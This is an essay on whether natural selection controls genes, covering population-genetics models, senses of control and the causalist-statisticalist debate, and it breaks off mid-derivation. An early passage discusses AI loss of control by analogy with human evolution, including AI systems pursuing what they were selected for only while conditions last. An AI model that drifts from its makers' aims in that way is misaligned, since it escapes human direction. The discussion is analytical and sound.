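# Does natural selection control genes? What it means for one system to control another

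## The dispute over whether natural selection controls genes

Natural selection is change in a population's make-up caused by heritable differences that affect survival and reproduction. It is one of the main reasons some DNA sequences are common today and others have disappeared. Some people conclude that natural selection controls genes. Others object that controlling a system means fixing what happens to it, or steering it towards a chosen result, and they doubt that selection does either. Both sides can accept the same biological facts. Much of their dispute is about what "control" requires, and the rest is about whether selection meets the stricter requirements.

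Darwin's language suits the first camp. He described selection as "daily and hourly scrutinizing throughout the world, every variation, even the slightest", a line quoted in Scientific American's *The Death of Natural Selection*. Without the metaphor, the claim is that if one of two competing versions of a sequence causes its carriers to leave more offspring, that version spreads and the other becomes rarer. The sequences that organisms carry today are the ones that survived this process.

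Selection can be fast enough to observe directly. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a chapter of an online genetics textbook, describes a macaque infected with SHIV, a monkey virus that carries a piece of HIV. Twelve weeks after infection, the animal received a drug against the virus. The amount of virus in its blood fell, then rose again as a drug-resistant mutant spread. The resistance mutation was too rare to detect in week 13, but every virus in the population had it by week 20. The drug changed the population's genetic makeup by changing which viruses could reproduce, without anyone editing their genes one by one. A defender of the first claim can reasonably argue that this is enough to count as control.

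The second camp replies that an engineer who says a thermostat controls a room's temperature means more than that the thermostat affects it. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) survey definitions of control from engineering, management and military command, and find that most include a process for reaching desired outcomes. Their own definition requires an ability to set attainable goals and then reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. On this view, humanity does not control the sunrise, because the sun will come up anyway. Selection seems not to meet this definition, since it has no obvious goal and a sequence with an advantage can still die out by bad luck. The second camp therefore argues that selection influences genes but does not control them.

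That objection combines two requirements for control, determining an outcome and aiming at it. An avalanche determines what happens to a hut in its path without aiming at anything, while a novice archer aims at the target but does little to determine where the arrow lands. The first requirement cannot demand certainty, or nothing would count as control. A commenter called Dakara makes this point in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies* with the example of a chair in one's own room. Somebody might be hiding there and moving it, so on a strict enough definition nobody knows that they control anything. On Kearns's account in *Control*, control comes in degrees, according to how probable the controller makes the result. But Kearns also requires the controller's wants or intentions to cause the result, so replacing certainty with probability is not enough to show that selection controls genes.

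The dispute matters to people who compare AI takeover with human evolution. In the usual comparison, which Katja Grace's essay *Have we really forsaken natural selection* sets out before questioning it, selection gave humans urges that once led to many children, but circumstances changed, and humans now satisfy the urges without having the children. People conclude that an AI system may do what its makers selected for only while conditions stay the same. If selection never controlled humans in the relevant sense, however, human evolution cannot be an example of a controller losing control. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects along these lines that evolution is not a person and has no goals. A different worry is that selection among AI systems will overpower the people trying to direct them. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that argument depends entirely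 on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

### DNA, alleles and fitness

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases. The order of the bases affects how an organism grows and functions. Cells copy their DNA when they divide, so the order passes from parent to offspring.

"A DNA sequence" can mean either a sequence type, which is an order of bases that many cells can share, or a sequence copy, which is one physical molecule with that order. Similarly, burning one copy of a novel doesn't destroy the novel as long as another copy survives. The LibreTexts chapter makes a similar point with a passage about Socrates. The hemlock destroyed both him and his genotype, his particular combination of genes, which has presumably never recurred. Some of his genes may still exist, though, because his descendants could have inherited them in other combinations.

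Alleles are alternative sequences found at the same place in the genome, an organism's full set of DNA. For example, one allele of the human gene MC1R has lost its normal function and is associated with red hair (MIT OpenCourseWare). New alleles come from mutation, a change in the order of bases. Copying is one way these random changes arise (Logan 2009, *A Primer on Population Genetics*).

Fitness is the expected reproductive success of a type in a given environment. "Expected" means that it is an average over the possible lives of organisms of that type, so a type can have high fitness even if the first organism to carry it is eaten young. A type's advantage can also depend on the environment. In the 1960s, biologists set up a test-tube system in which molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, multiplied with the help of a copying enzyme. Lewontin (1970) reports in *The Units of Selection*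 that when the mixture contained a chemical that hinders RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional reproductive advantage of one type over another. If carriers of one allele leave 101 offspring for every 100 that carriers of the other leave, s is 0.01. Because s depends only on this ratio, the alleles' shares would change in the same way if every organism in the population left twice as many offspring.

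Organisms live, die and reproduce, and their alleles are passed on or lost with them. LibreTexts' *Selection* describes an organism with a genotype that would make it highly fertile and another allele that causes a fatal childhood disease. The organism dies before it can reproduce, so the alleles that would have made it fertile are not passed on. What happens to an allele therefore depends partly on the other alleles in the same organism.

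Allele frequencies also change by chance. This is called genetic drift, and it is strongest in small populations. Some organisms leave more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to their genes, and in a small group these differences do not average out. If neither of two alleles has an advantage and no other force acts, the expected frequency of each in the next generation equals its current frequency. Olito, in *Pop. Gen. III*, calls this baseline "the law of constancy of allele frequencies." The actual frequency still changes by chance, and in a finite population it eventually reaches 0% or 100%. In Pearson's *Hardy-Weinberg Equilibrium and Selection Mathematical Models*, an allele that starts at 70% in a population of 50 has a 30% chance of eventually being lost. An allele that has replaced all the alternatives has reached fixation, and only a new mutation or a newcomer from another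 population can then bring an alternative back.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do the same. Lewontin wrote that the population will undergo evolutionary change while all three principles hold.

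The principles specify no mechanism of inheritance, so they would apply to cultural transmission as well as to DNA. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population rises, although neither strain takes anything from the other.

The third principle needs correcting, as *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) explains with a population of tall and short individuals. Height is heritable, and the tall individuals have more offspring in the first generation. In the second generation, height makes no difference to reproduction. The population still becomes taller between the first generation and the second, even though fitness is not heritable. The trait, rather than fitness, has to pass from parent to offspring. Lewontin's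 later wording reflects this and is the better version to use: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents in the features that vary, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

Counting offspring is itself a simplification. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of individual that both reproduce by splitting in two, but one type does so faster. The faster type takes over even though no individual leaves more offspring than any other. The simplification does no harm when all individuals reproduce at the same time, as they do in the example below.

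None of the conditions requires a goal, or anything that compares the population with one. People who think control requires a goal will count this against the first claim, while those who think it requires only a dependable effect will see no problem.

### A population with two sequences

An example is a population of 10,000 haploid organisms, meaning that each has a single copy of its genome. At one place in the genome, each organism has either sequence A or sequence B, and the organisms are otherwise alike. Carriers of A leave 1% more offspring on average than carriers of B, so the selection coefficient, s, is 0.01. Offspring have the same sequence as their parent. All the organisms reproduce at the same time and then die, and the environment has room for 10,000 of their offspring.

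Write p for the frequency of A, meaning the fraction of the population that carries it, and p′ for its frequency one generation later. For every offspring of a B carrier there are on average 1 + s offspring of an A carrier. The A offspring are therefore in proportion to p(1 + s), and the B offspring in proportion to 1 − p. These add up to 1 + sp, and dividing A's part by the total gives

p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

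If the numbers start out equal, p = 0.5. The top of the fraction is then 0.5 × 1.01 = 0.505 and the bottom is 1 + 0.005 = 1.005, which gives about 0.5025. In a population of 10,000, A goes from 5,000 carriers to about 5,025.

A shift of 25 organisms is small, and the equation gives only the expected result. If chance decides which offspring find room, chance alone will typically move the count by about 50 either way. Drift can therefore easily hide or reverse the effect of selection in a single generation. But the advantage pushes in the same direction every generation, while the chance changes partly cancel. After 100 generations, the equation puts A at about 73%, some 2,300 carriers above where it started, while the typical scatter from chance has grown only to roughly 400.

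ICTS's *Population Genetics Course* makes the long run easier to see by rewriting the equation in terms of the ratio of A's frequency to B's, which grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. Starting from equal numbers, A takes about 460 generations to reach 99%, and going from 1% to 50% also takes about 460. Going from a single carrier in 10,000 to 50% takes about 930, provided that the carrier's line does not die out by chance first. Making A a hundred times rarer only doubles the wait, because the time depends on the logarithm of the initial ratio.

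The resistant virus in the infected macaque had an advantage much larger than 1%. LibreTexts reports that it made up about 65% of the viral population four weeks after treatment began, with roughly one viral generation a day and an effective population of 150,000. If the mutation started as a single copy when treatment began, these figures imply an advantage of about 56% per generation (s ≈ 0.56).

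The equation also gives the first claim its most precise form. Lewontin notes that when two haploid types compete and their relative fitness does not depend on how common each is, no stable mixture is possible and one type will disappear. According to the equation, that type is B, whatever A's starting frequency, as long as it is above zero. The fitnesses are therefore enough to predict the outcome. The second camp can accept this calculation and still ask whether real populations reach the predicted outcome, and whether anything in the process was trying to reach it.

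### Four senses of control

Arguments about selection and genes go wrong when one side proves control in a weak sense and the other denies it in a strong one. Even the idea of a goal covers more than one possibility. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a classic account of regulation in machines and organisms, takes the goal as given from outside: an incubator has to stay hot and a refrigerator cold, and the theory asks only how a regulator can keep them that way. Holding a system to a target is one ability, and being able to bring it to any of several targets is another. Four senses of control are worth separating:

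- Difference-making control is the weakest sense, in which X controls Y if changing X would change Y.
- In outcome-fixing control, X controls Y only if X settles which state Y ends in.
- In feedback control, X detects Y's deviation from a reference state and acts to reduce it.
- In goal-directed control, X can bring Y to whichever of several states X aims at.

Selection could pass one of these tests and fail another, so the sections below cover them one at a time, starting with what X and Y are supposed to be.

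## Naming what controls and what is controlled

"Selection controls genes" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which system controls and which is controlled. In the population described above, sequence A gradually becomes more common relative to sequence B. If "genes" refers to A's share of the population, selection has had a large effect on genes. But selection has not turned any B into an A, so it has had no such effect if "genes" refers to the DNA molecules inside the organisms. Someone who defends the claim because A's share rose and someone who rejects it because no molecule changed do not yet disagree, because they are using "genes" to mean different things.

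### What might do the controlling

The obvious controller is natural selection itself, but the term has a wide and a narrow meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* distinguishes a "capacious" sense, which covers Darwin's whole process including inheritance, from a "focused" sense, which covers only one element of it, such as the link between having a trait and leaving more offspring. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached the theory independently, complained of a similar ambiguity in a letter to Darwin on 2 July 1866. He wrote that the *Origin of Species* used "natural selection" sometimes for the preservation of favourable variations and sometimes for the resulting change.

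Selection in the wide sense is a change in a population's make-up, so it cannot also control that change, just as a room's warming cannot control the room's temperature. A heater might control the temperature, and its equivalent in a population has to come before the change in allele frequencies.

The environment is a better candidate, because people can often change it without changing the sequences, as researchers did when they gave the infected macaque its drug. But an environment can favour one variant over another only if the population contains both. Without a resistant mutant, the same drug might have kept the virus scarce, and no resistance allele would have spread.

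The fitness difference between two types is the best predictor of what happens to their frequencies, but it is not a separate object. When a marble rolls along a tilted plank, the difference in height between the two ends matters, but the only way to change that difference is to move an end of the plank. Similarly, the only way to change a selection coefficient is to change the environment, the sequences, or what the sequences do.

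Other genes are also candidates. A's 1% advantage is only over B. If a newcomer brought in a third sequence whose carriers left 2% more offspring than A's, A would eventually decline, even though neither A nor the climate had changed. Genes in the same body can also affect one another's chances of being passed on. Cheng (2025), in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, describes an imaginary male mouse with a gene on its X chromosome that stops sperm without the gene from developing. Sperm with a Y chromosome lack the gene, so all the mouse's offspring are female. For sequences on the Y chromosome, the gene is a part of the environment that prevents them from being passed on. Biologists have found similar genes in fruit flies.

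These candidates are compatible, because the drug, the effects of the resistance mutation and the weaknesses of the competing viruses together produce a fitness difference, and the frequencies change accordingly. (Whether the fitness difference causes the change or only summarises it is a separate dispute.) The claim is clearest when the named controller is the part that somebody could have changed, as in "giving the drug controlled the frequency of the resistance allele".

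### What might be controlled

A single DNA molecule is the least promising candidate for the controlled system. Its sequence depends on the molecule that served as its template, plus any copying errors and later damage. Selection affects whether the molecule leaves further copies, but it does not change its sequence. Darwin made a similar point in the *Origin* when he complained that some writers thought selection produced variability, when it meant "only the preservation of such variations as occur". The comparison of editions at Darwin Online shows that this passage first appeared in the 1861 edition.

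An allele's frequency is a much more promising candidate for what natural selection controls. It is a property of a population, so births and deaths can change it even if every molecule keeps its sequence.

The content of a lineage's genome is harder to judge, because "lineage" can mean a whole population followed through time or a single line of descent. Suppose that A eventually replaces B. The population's typical genome has changed from B to A. Selection affected which lines of descent continued, but no single line changed from B to A. Mutation aside, B appears in every generation of a B carrier's descendants until that line dies out, and all of a surviving organism's ancestors, back to the start, carried A.

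That leaves the traits of one organism, such as its height or its resistance to a drug, which develop during its life from its genes and surroundings. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether selection helps explain these traits.

### Genes on both sides

Whichever of these systems is being controlled, genes are also among the causes. The resistant virus spread partly because its sequence let it multiply in the presence of the drug. If two sequences had no effect on anything, neither could have an advantage. Selection is therefore not a system separate from the genes that acts on them.

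The biologist Richard Dawkins's distinction between replicators and vehicles helps to separate the two roles. A replicator is anything that gets copied, such as a DNA sequence. A vehicle is a larger unit, usually an organism, that carries replicators and whose survival and reproduction affect how many copies those replicators leave. In the example, A and B are replicators and the 10,000 organisms are vehicles. A's advantage comes entirely from its effect on the organisms that carry it.

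Dawkins also described organisms as the "survival machines" of their genes. The underlying claim is more modest than the phrase, which makes it sound as if the genes are in charge. A gene "for" long legs is one whose carriers have longer legs than carriers of the alternative version, other things being equal, so the gene has difference-making control over leg length. Selection can have the same kind of control over how common the gene is. This is not circular, because the gene's effect on an organism and the fraction of organisms that carry the gene are different variables.

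Organisms also alter the environment that selects among them, which makes it harder to name one as the controller of the other. Biologists call this reciprocal causation: one process affects another, which then affects the first. Peahens' preferences influence which tails spread among peacocks, and those tails influence which preferences benefit peahens. A beaver's dam creates a pond, and the pond affects which beavers do well. Much of any species' environment consists of other organisms, which have genes of their own. According to Darwin's *Origin*, if a country's climate changed, the numbers of some inhabitants would change, and that alone would seriously affect many of the others.

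In 1961 Ernst Mayr distinguished "ultimate" causes such as selection, which explain why a feature exists, from "proximate" causes such as physiology, which explain how it works. Critics reply that how organisms develop and behave can change the selection they face, so proximate causes belong in evolutionary explanations too. Defenders of Mayr's distinction think this argument confuses two kinds of explanation.

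Most of that argument doesn't affect the question of control, but it does matter how separate the two systems are. The researchers could have withheld the macaque's drug whatever genes the viruses carried. Nobody can set wild peahens' preferences that independently, because the preferences are partly inherited and evolve along with the peacocks' tails. So "the environment controls allele frequencies" describes two systems in the case of the drug, but something closer to two parts of one system in the case of the peafowl. One part of a system can still control another, as a thermostat and a heater control the temperature of the same house, but then it is misleading to describe selection as acting from outside.

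### Sober and Neander on populations and individuals

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that selection can explain why a population contains certain traits but not why any individual has them. Sober's illustration, which Cheng retells, is a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but to explain why Sam, one of the children, can, one would have to find out how Sam learned to read. Similarly, an organism has sequence A because its parent had A.

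On Sober's view, organisms, unlike the children, do owe their existence to earlier selection, but this does not explain why an organism has A rather than B. If selection had favoured B for the past hundred generations, the organism's parent might never have lived, but then the organism would not have lived either, with A or with B. *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* (Helgeson 2015) sets out a minimal example of Sober's. Organism 1 has trait b, survives, and leaves one offspring, organism 3. Had selection favoured trait B instead, organism 2 would have survived and left organism 4. Selection may explain why organism 3 exists rather than organism 4, but it explains why organism 3 has b rather than B only if organisms 3 and 4 are somehow the same individual.

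Some of Sober's critics think that organisms 3 and 4 could be the same individual. The usual reason for denying this is origin essentialism, the doctrine that an organism could not have had different parents, and these critics object to resting a biological conclusion on metaphysics. Helgeson replies that they need some metaphysics too. Someone who says "if I had walked to work, I would have arrived at 9:30" is talking about a person whose life was the same up to that morning. Organisms 3 and 4 have no such shared past, so anyone who calls them the same individual needs to give a reason. Helgeson found that no critic had worked one out, and Witteveen (2019) reached the same conclusion four years later in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*.

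Other critics raise objections that don't concern identity. Bence Nanay argues that an organism could inherit A from its mother only because its mother survived, and that where resources are scarce, she survived only because rivals without A died. Witteveen replies that if the mother had died young, her offspring would never have existed, so it would have had neither A nor the alternative. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, argues that Sober's side relies on a flawed test of what is relevant to an explanation. Witteveen rejects that argument too, and Cheng agrees with Witteveen.

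Karen Neander's 1988 objection starts from cumulative selection, in which repeated rounds of selection build up a complex trait. Selection at one stage changes which variants can arise at the next. Suppose a second mutation is useful only in organisms that already carry A, and occurs once in a million births. The two mutations would occur together about once in a million generations while only one organism carries A, but about once in 100 generations once all 10,000 organisms carry it. By spreading A, selection made the combination 10,000 times more likely to appear in any given generation, though it did not cause the second mutation.

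Neander seems to be right about this, and Sober can agree. Denis Walsh, whose analysis Cheng recounts, pointed out that "selection explains why an organism has the trait" is ambiguous. It can mean that selection explains why there is some organism with the trait, which cumulative selection supports. It can also mean that selection explains why a particular organism has the trait, and Sober denied only this second claim. *Natural Selection's Explanatory Scope* (McLoone 2022) likewise treats the origin of new traits and the traits of individuals as separate debates.

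Both philosophers were arguing about explanation, but their positions apply fairly directly to difference-making control, because both depend on what would have been different if selection had gone differently. If Sober is right, selection can control how many organisms carry A, and even which organisms exist, but not whether a given organism has A rather than B. If Neander is right, selection also has some control over which sequence types ever come into existence. A sequence that took ten successive mutations might never have appeared if selection had not spread the intermediate versions. This substantially supports the claim that selection controls genes, and is easy to miss if one thinks of selection as a sieve. But the control is indirect, because the mutations still have to happen.

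Cheng's most convincing exception to Sober's view is a bacterium that acquires a gene through direct contact with a bacterium from another species in which selection has kept the gene for generations. If selection had removed the gene from the donor species, the recipient could have had the same parent and the same life up to that contact, but ended up without the gene. McLoone had earlier answered that a bacterium without the gene would not be the same bacterium, and that such cases are rare. Cheng finds both answers weak because the gene is a small part of the genome and microbes often exchange genes this way.

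Another exception involves traits rather than sequences. Tim Lewens imagined a trait that develops in an organism only if enough of the organisms around it have it too. If selection keeps the proportion high enough, it helps to produce the trait in each individual. Witteveen classes this as a developmental explanation that happens to include selection, and so as no threat to Sober's view. The classification hardly matters for control, because a change in selection would have changed the individual. It is therefore too strong to say that selection never controls an individual's genes or traits, although this is close to the truth for the DNA of organisms that get all of it from their parents.

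### Darwin's breeder

Some of the appeal of saying that selection controls genes comes from Darwin's comparison of nature with a breeder. Pigeon breeders who let only the birds with the largest tails mate can expect larger tails in later generations, and Darwin argued that the struggle for existence has similar effects. The book *Darwin's Argument by Analogy* attributes the similarity to breeding and the struggle for existence both being systematic, in that they tend to favour the same traits each time. Darwin thought nature was more powerful because breeders can work only on features they can see, whereas nature can act "on every internal organ, on every shade of constitutional difference" (Darwin Online).

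But a breeder is separate from the pigeons, and can have a preference before any of the birds hatch or change it while the birds stay the same. The breeder also decides which birds mate. Gibson (2025) describes several difficulties for the comparison, one of which is that nature had no plausible counterpart to this strict control over reproduction. Cold weather kills animals with thin coats because thin coats lose heat, and nothing judges the coats. In the wild, animals' own traits help determine which of them reproduce, as the breeder's judgement does on a farm.

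Wallace thought the comparison was misleading readers. His letter mentions two recent critics who had objected that selection needs an intelligent chooser or some kind of thought and direction, and he blamed Darwin's habit of writing about nature as if it were a person. He urged Darwin to adopt Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" instead. Darwin had already conceded in 1861 that "natural selection" was, taken literally, a misnomer, and explained that by "Nature" he meant only the combined action and product of many natural laws. Darwin, in *To A. R. Wallace 5 July [1866]*, agreed that Spencer's phrase had advantages, but objected that it could not serve as a noun governing a verb. His objection was reasonable, but it helps to explain the confusion, because making "natural selection" the subject of verbs like "preserves" or "controls" implies that something in nature does the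 selecting, whether or not anything does.

People can put a separate selector back, as breeders do and as the researchers did when they gave the drug to the macaque. In those cases, naming the breeder, the researchers or the drug as the controller is more exact than naming natural selection.

### Mistaking control of frequencies for control of individuals

The usual mistake is to show that selection controls how common a sequence is, and then conclude that it controls which sequence an individual has. In Witteveen's example, Rose always has blue-eyed partners because she strongly prefers blue eyes. Her preference explains why all her partners have been blue-eyed, but not why Thom, her current partner, has blue eyes. He had them before they met and would have had them whatever she preferred.

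The mistake is harder to notice when the same noun refers to both the population and its members. "The virus became resistant" is true of the viral population in the macaque but not of the typical virus in it, which was copied from a resistant virus and so had the resistance mutation from the start. "The human genome" can likewise mean the sequences typical of the species or the DNA of one person.

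One way to catch the slip is to ask what would have been there if selection had gone differently. Without the drug, the macaque would probably have carried mostly susceptible viruses in week 20, but these would have been different viruses, descended from different ancestors, rather than the same viruses with a different sequence. If the answer is "different individuals", the evidence supports only control over the make-up of the population. If the answer is "the same individual with a different sequence", as with Cheng's bacterium, whoever makes the claim should be able to explain how selection affected that individual.

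People who reject the claim can make the same mistake in reverse. Because selection did not change the DNA of any individual virus in the macaque, they wrongly conclude that it had no control over which sequences were common in the viral population.

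## Testing whether selection is a cause of genetic change

Allele frequencies are the best candidate for something that selection controls. To control them in even the weakest sense, selection must make a difference to them, and whether it does is disputed. Alleles with an advantage tend to spread, which seems to show that it does, but since 2002 a group of philosophers has argued that selection does not cause allele frequencies to change, any more than a country's average income causes its citizens to earn what they do. If they are right, selection itself does not control allele frequencies even in this weak sense.

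### Causes as handles

Interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, provides a way to test whether selection causes genetic change. An intervention is a change made to one variable alone, to see whether another changes with it. According to Woodward, X causes Y if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values. Lauren Ross compares causes to handles in *Causal Explanation in Biology*, a chapter for a book expected in 2026, because anyone who could move one would gain some control over its effects.

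A barometer's reading falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring on a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives a harder case, in which an experimenter gives patients a useless drug. Being given the drug speeds their recovery, but only through a placebo effect. The word "alone" matters because an intervention on X must affect Y only through X to show that X causes Y.

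The intervention does not have to be something people can do. The moon's position causes the tides, although no one can move the moon. A change in the climate can therefore count as an intervention on a population, just as a researcher's action can, if it meets the same conditions.

Interventions can also distinguish selection from drift that looks like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on natural selection gives a hypothetical example of two plant genotypes that grow and reproduce equally well in the same conditions. Their seeds scatter at random over a patchwork of clean and lead-contaminated soil, and more of one genotype's seeds happen to land on the lead. That genotype then leaves fewer seeds, and someone who only counted plants might conclude that selection was acting against it. But swapping one genotype for the other on the same patch would not change the number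 of seeds produced there. The difference in reproduction is therefore due to drift rather than selection, because the genotypes did not cause it.

Unlike the plants, the macaque's viruses pass this test. Giving the macaque the drug changed one feature of the viruses' environment, and the resistance allele spread. A single animal with no untreated twin is weak evidence on its own, but there is little doubt about why a mutation that protects against the drug spread once the drug was present. The imaginary population of 10,000 also passes. If the environment gave the 1% advantage to B instead of A, A would fall from 50% to about 27% in 100 generations, rather than rising to 73%. The environment therefore has difference-making control over A's frequency.

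### How little difference-making requires

Difference-making control is common. In *Causal Control*, Ross discusses the philosopher David Lewis's example of a car crash whose causes include ice on the road, a blind corner, and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother, without whom the driver would not have existed. Nobody would say that the grandmother's birth controlled the car. Likewise, showing only that selection makes a difference to genes does not show that it has more control over them than her birth had over the crash.

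Ross also uses the term "causal control" for this minimum, but is more interested in why some causes are more useful for control than others. Lack of sleep makes people more likely to catch flu, so it has some causal control over flu. Doctors still name the virus as the cause, and Ross argues that this choice is not arbitrary, because targeting the virus gives control that is specific (it works on most or all cases of the disease), probable (it is likely to succeed in each case) and stable (it works for patients with different genes and surroundings). To explain "probable", Ross compares two light switches, one that puts the light into the chosen state 99% of the time and one that does so 60% of the time. Both give some control over the light, but the first is better because it is more reliable.

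The later chapter lists speed, strength and stability. Selection's speed varies widely. The resistance allele took over the macaque's viruses within weeks, but the 460 generations that A needs to go from 50% to 99% would last over 9,000 years in a species with 20-year generations. Selection is often unstable, as with Lewontin's RNA mutant, whose advantage depended on a single chemical. Its strength, which is roughly what the earlier paper calls probable control, depends on how often the favoured allele takes over in practice.

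Writers on AI have also begun to use the term "causal control". In *Can AI systems have free will?*, Christian List (2025) makes it one of three conditions for free will, alongside being an agent with goals and having alternatives to choose from. For List, a system has causal control over its actions if its intentional states, such as goals and beliefs, are the difference-making causes of those actions. This means that the system would not have acted without the state, and would still have acted with the same state in similar circumstances. For example, a person raises an arm to vote "yes" because they intend to vote, and would not raise it otherwise. An AI system meets the condition if its goals and representations sometimes explain what it does better than the details of its algorithm do.

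The second requirement is stricter than Woodward's minimum, which requires only one set of circumstances in which X matters. The macaque's drug could still meet this stricter requirement. Without the drug, the resistance allele would probably have stayed rare, and in another treated animal with the same infection and mutation, it would probably have spread again. The drug has no goals or beliefs, but making a difference doesn't require them. List's systems have them because List looks for difference-makers among an agent's intentional states. A successful intervention doesn't show whether control needs a controller.

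### The argument that selection is only a summary

Causalists hold that natural selection is a cause of evolution, and statisticalists hold that it only summarises individual births and deaths. Sober's *The Nature of Selection* is the standard statement of the causalist view. It treats selection and drift as something like forces, which push allele frequencies as gravity and wind push a falling leaf. Two papers began the challenge to this view in 2002, one by Mohan Matthen and André Ariew and the other, *The Trials of Life*, by Walsh, Lewens and Ariew. *The Trials of Life* concluded that selection and drift are not forces and that they explain changes by appeal to the statistical structure of populations.

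Their argument starts from the mathematics. Matthen and Ariew drew attention to a result called Li's theorem, which Otsuka (2016) sets out in *A critical review of the statisticalist debate*. If W is the growth rate of each type in a population, and W̄ is the average growth rate, then in one generation the average changes by

ΔW̄ = Var(W) / W̄

where Var(W) is the variance, a measure of how much the growth rates differ. In the example with A and B, the growth rates are 1.01 and 1, and the types start out equally common. The average is 1.005 and the variance is 0.000025, so the theorem gives a rise of about 0.0000249. Counting gives the same answer: A's share rises to 0.50249, which makes the new average about 1.0050249.

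This calculation does not depend on biology. Suppose someone has £5,000 in each of two savings accounts, one paying 1% interest and the other paying none. After a year the first account holds 50.25% of the money, just as A makes up 50.25% of the population after one generation. Li's theorem applies in both cases. The theorem is a special case of the Price equation, which gives the change in a trait's average as the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring (how much the two rise and fall together), divided by the average number of offspring. Both equations follow from algebra and the definitions of their terms. Matthen and Ariew therefore called selection "mathematical in nature, and independent of the particular causal laws that produce growth".

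Organisms are born, reproduce and die, and each of these events has its own causes, such as a hard frost or a hungry fox. Once the events have happened, the new allele frequencies follow by counting. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017), in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*, use a comparison with two particles moving apart in a container while their centre of mass stays still. If something knocks one particle off course, the centre of mass also moves, without a second push, because its position depends on where the two particles are. Statisticalists think selection is related to births and deaths in a similar way, so a biologist who lists every cause of every birth and death and then adds selection has counted something twice.

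The last step is to separate two meanings of "fitness". One is an individual organism's capacity to survive and reproduce, which depends on things like its speed and resistance to disease. The other is the growth rate of a type, an abstract class with many members. According to Walsh and colleagues, the equations of population genetics use only the second. So these equations can predict and explain how a population's make-up will change, but they do not identify what causes the change.

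Walsh and colleagues limit their thesis that selection is not a cause to the mathematical models that came after Darwin. They accept that Darwin himself described a causal process, in which individuals succeed or fail in the struggle for existence. They could also accept that the drug changed which viruses multiplied and so which allele became common, but they deny that the fitness difference between the two types was a further cause of the change. Even if the statisticalists are right, then, the claim that the environment has difference-making control over allele frequencies still holds, but the claim that selection has such control would need rewording.

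Walsh (2010) argues in *Not a sure thing* that differences in trait fitness cannot be causes because they break a rule about causes called the Sure Thing Principle. Under this rule, if X makes Y more likely in every part of a population, then X makes Y more likely in the population as a whole, as long as changing X does not change how the population divides into parts.

The argument uses a formula by the geneticist John Gillespie, in which a type's fitness is its average number of offspring minus a correction, which is the variance in that number divided by the population size. Variance lowers fitness because an unusually large brood also increases the total number of offspring, which limits how much the type's share can grow. Suppose an erratic type averages 1.01 offspring with a variance of 3, and a steady type averages 1 with a variance of 1. In a group of 100, the erratic type's fitness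 is 0.98 and the steady type's is 0.99. In a population of 1,000, they are 1.007 and 0.999. So if ten groups of 100 make up a population of 1,000, the steady type seems to be fitter in every group and the erratic type fitter overall.

Causalists reply that the population size in Gillespie's formula is a biological fact that doesn't depend on where someone draws the boundaries. If each group lives on its own island with room for 100, the steady type has the advantage both on each island and overall. If all 1,000 organisms share the same limited space, the erratic type has the advantage, and the ten groups are arbitrary divisions. Causalists also accuse Walsh of treating ordinary probabilities, which describe correlations, as if they described the results of interventions. The first reply seems enough to remove the contradiction, because the same population can't have room for only 100 organisms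 and also for 1,000.

### What causalists say about the mathematics

The main argument is weakest where it infers from the mathematics that there are no causes. The two savings accounts fit Li's theorem, but one still grows faster because of its interest rate. Roberta Millstein and colleagues, whose 2009 reply Otsuka discusses, make this point with the equation (p + q)² = p² + 2pq + q². A geneticist can use it to work out how common each genotype will be when organisms mate at random, and someone else can use it to divide a square into four rectangles. The equation is a mathematical truth in both cases, so we can't tell from that whether a particular use describes a causal process.

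In Millstein's own account of that process, selection is discriminate sampling, in which physical differences between organisms affect which of them reproduce, and drift is indiscriminate sampling, in which those differences have no effect. The distinction is useful for the plants on the lead-filled soil because a count of seeds alone would not reveal which kind of sampling had taken place.

Otsuka thinks this answer is incomplete, because Millstein and colleagues still have to show that the two processes produce the changes the equations describe. Matthen had asked why drift does not appear in an infinite population if indiscriminate sampling occurs in populations of every size. A causalist needs a theory that specifies the role of population size. Alex Rosenberg and Frederic Bouchard tried to base the equations on a causal principle: if one competing population is fitter than another in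 some environment, it will probably be larger at some later time. Otsuka agrees with the strategy but points out that nobody has derived the exact equations from such a loose comparison.

Otsuka's alternative is to begin with explicit assumptions about what causes what, using the theory of causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. A parent's alleles affect a trait, and the trait affects how many offspring the parent has. The offspring inherit the alleles, which affect the same trait in them. Other influences on the trait and on reproduction are independent, and all the effects are linear, meaning that twice the cause has twice the effect. From these assumptions Otsuka derives the breeder's equation, a standard formula for how a trait responds to selection, among others. With only one place in the genome that matters, the change in the trait's average is

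ΔZ̄ = βα² Var(X) / W̄

where X is 1 for carriers of A and 0 for carriers of B, α is the effect of carrying A on the trait, β is the effect of one unit of the trait on the number of offspring, and W̄ is the average number of offspring.

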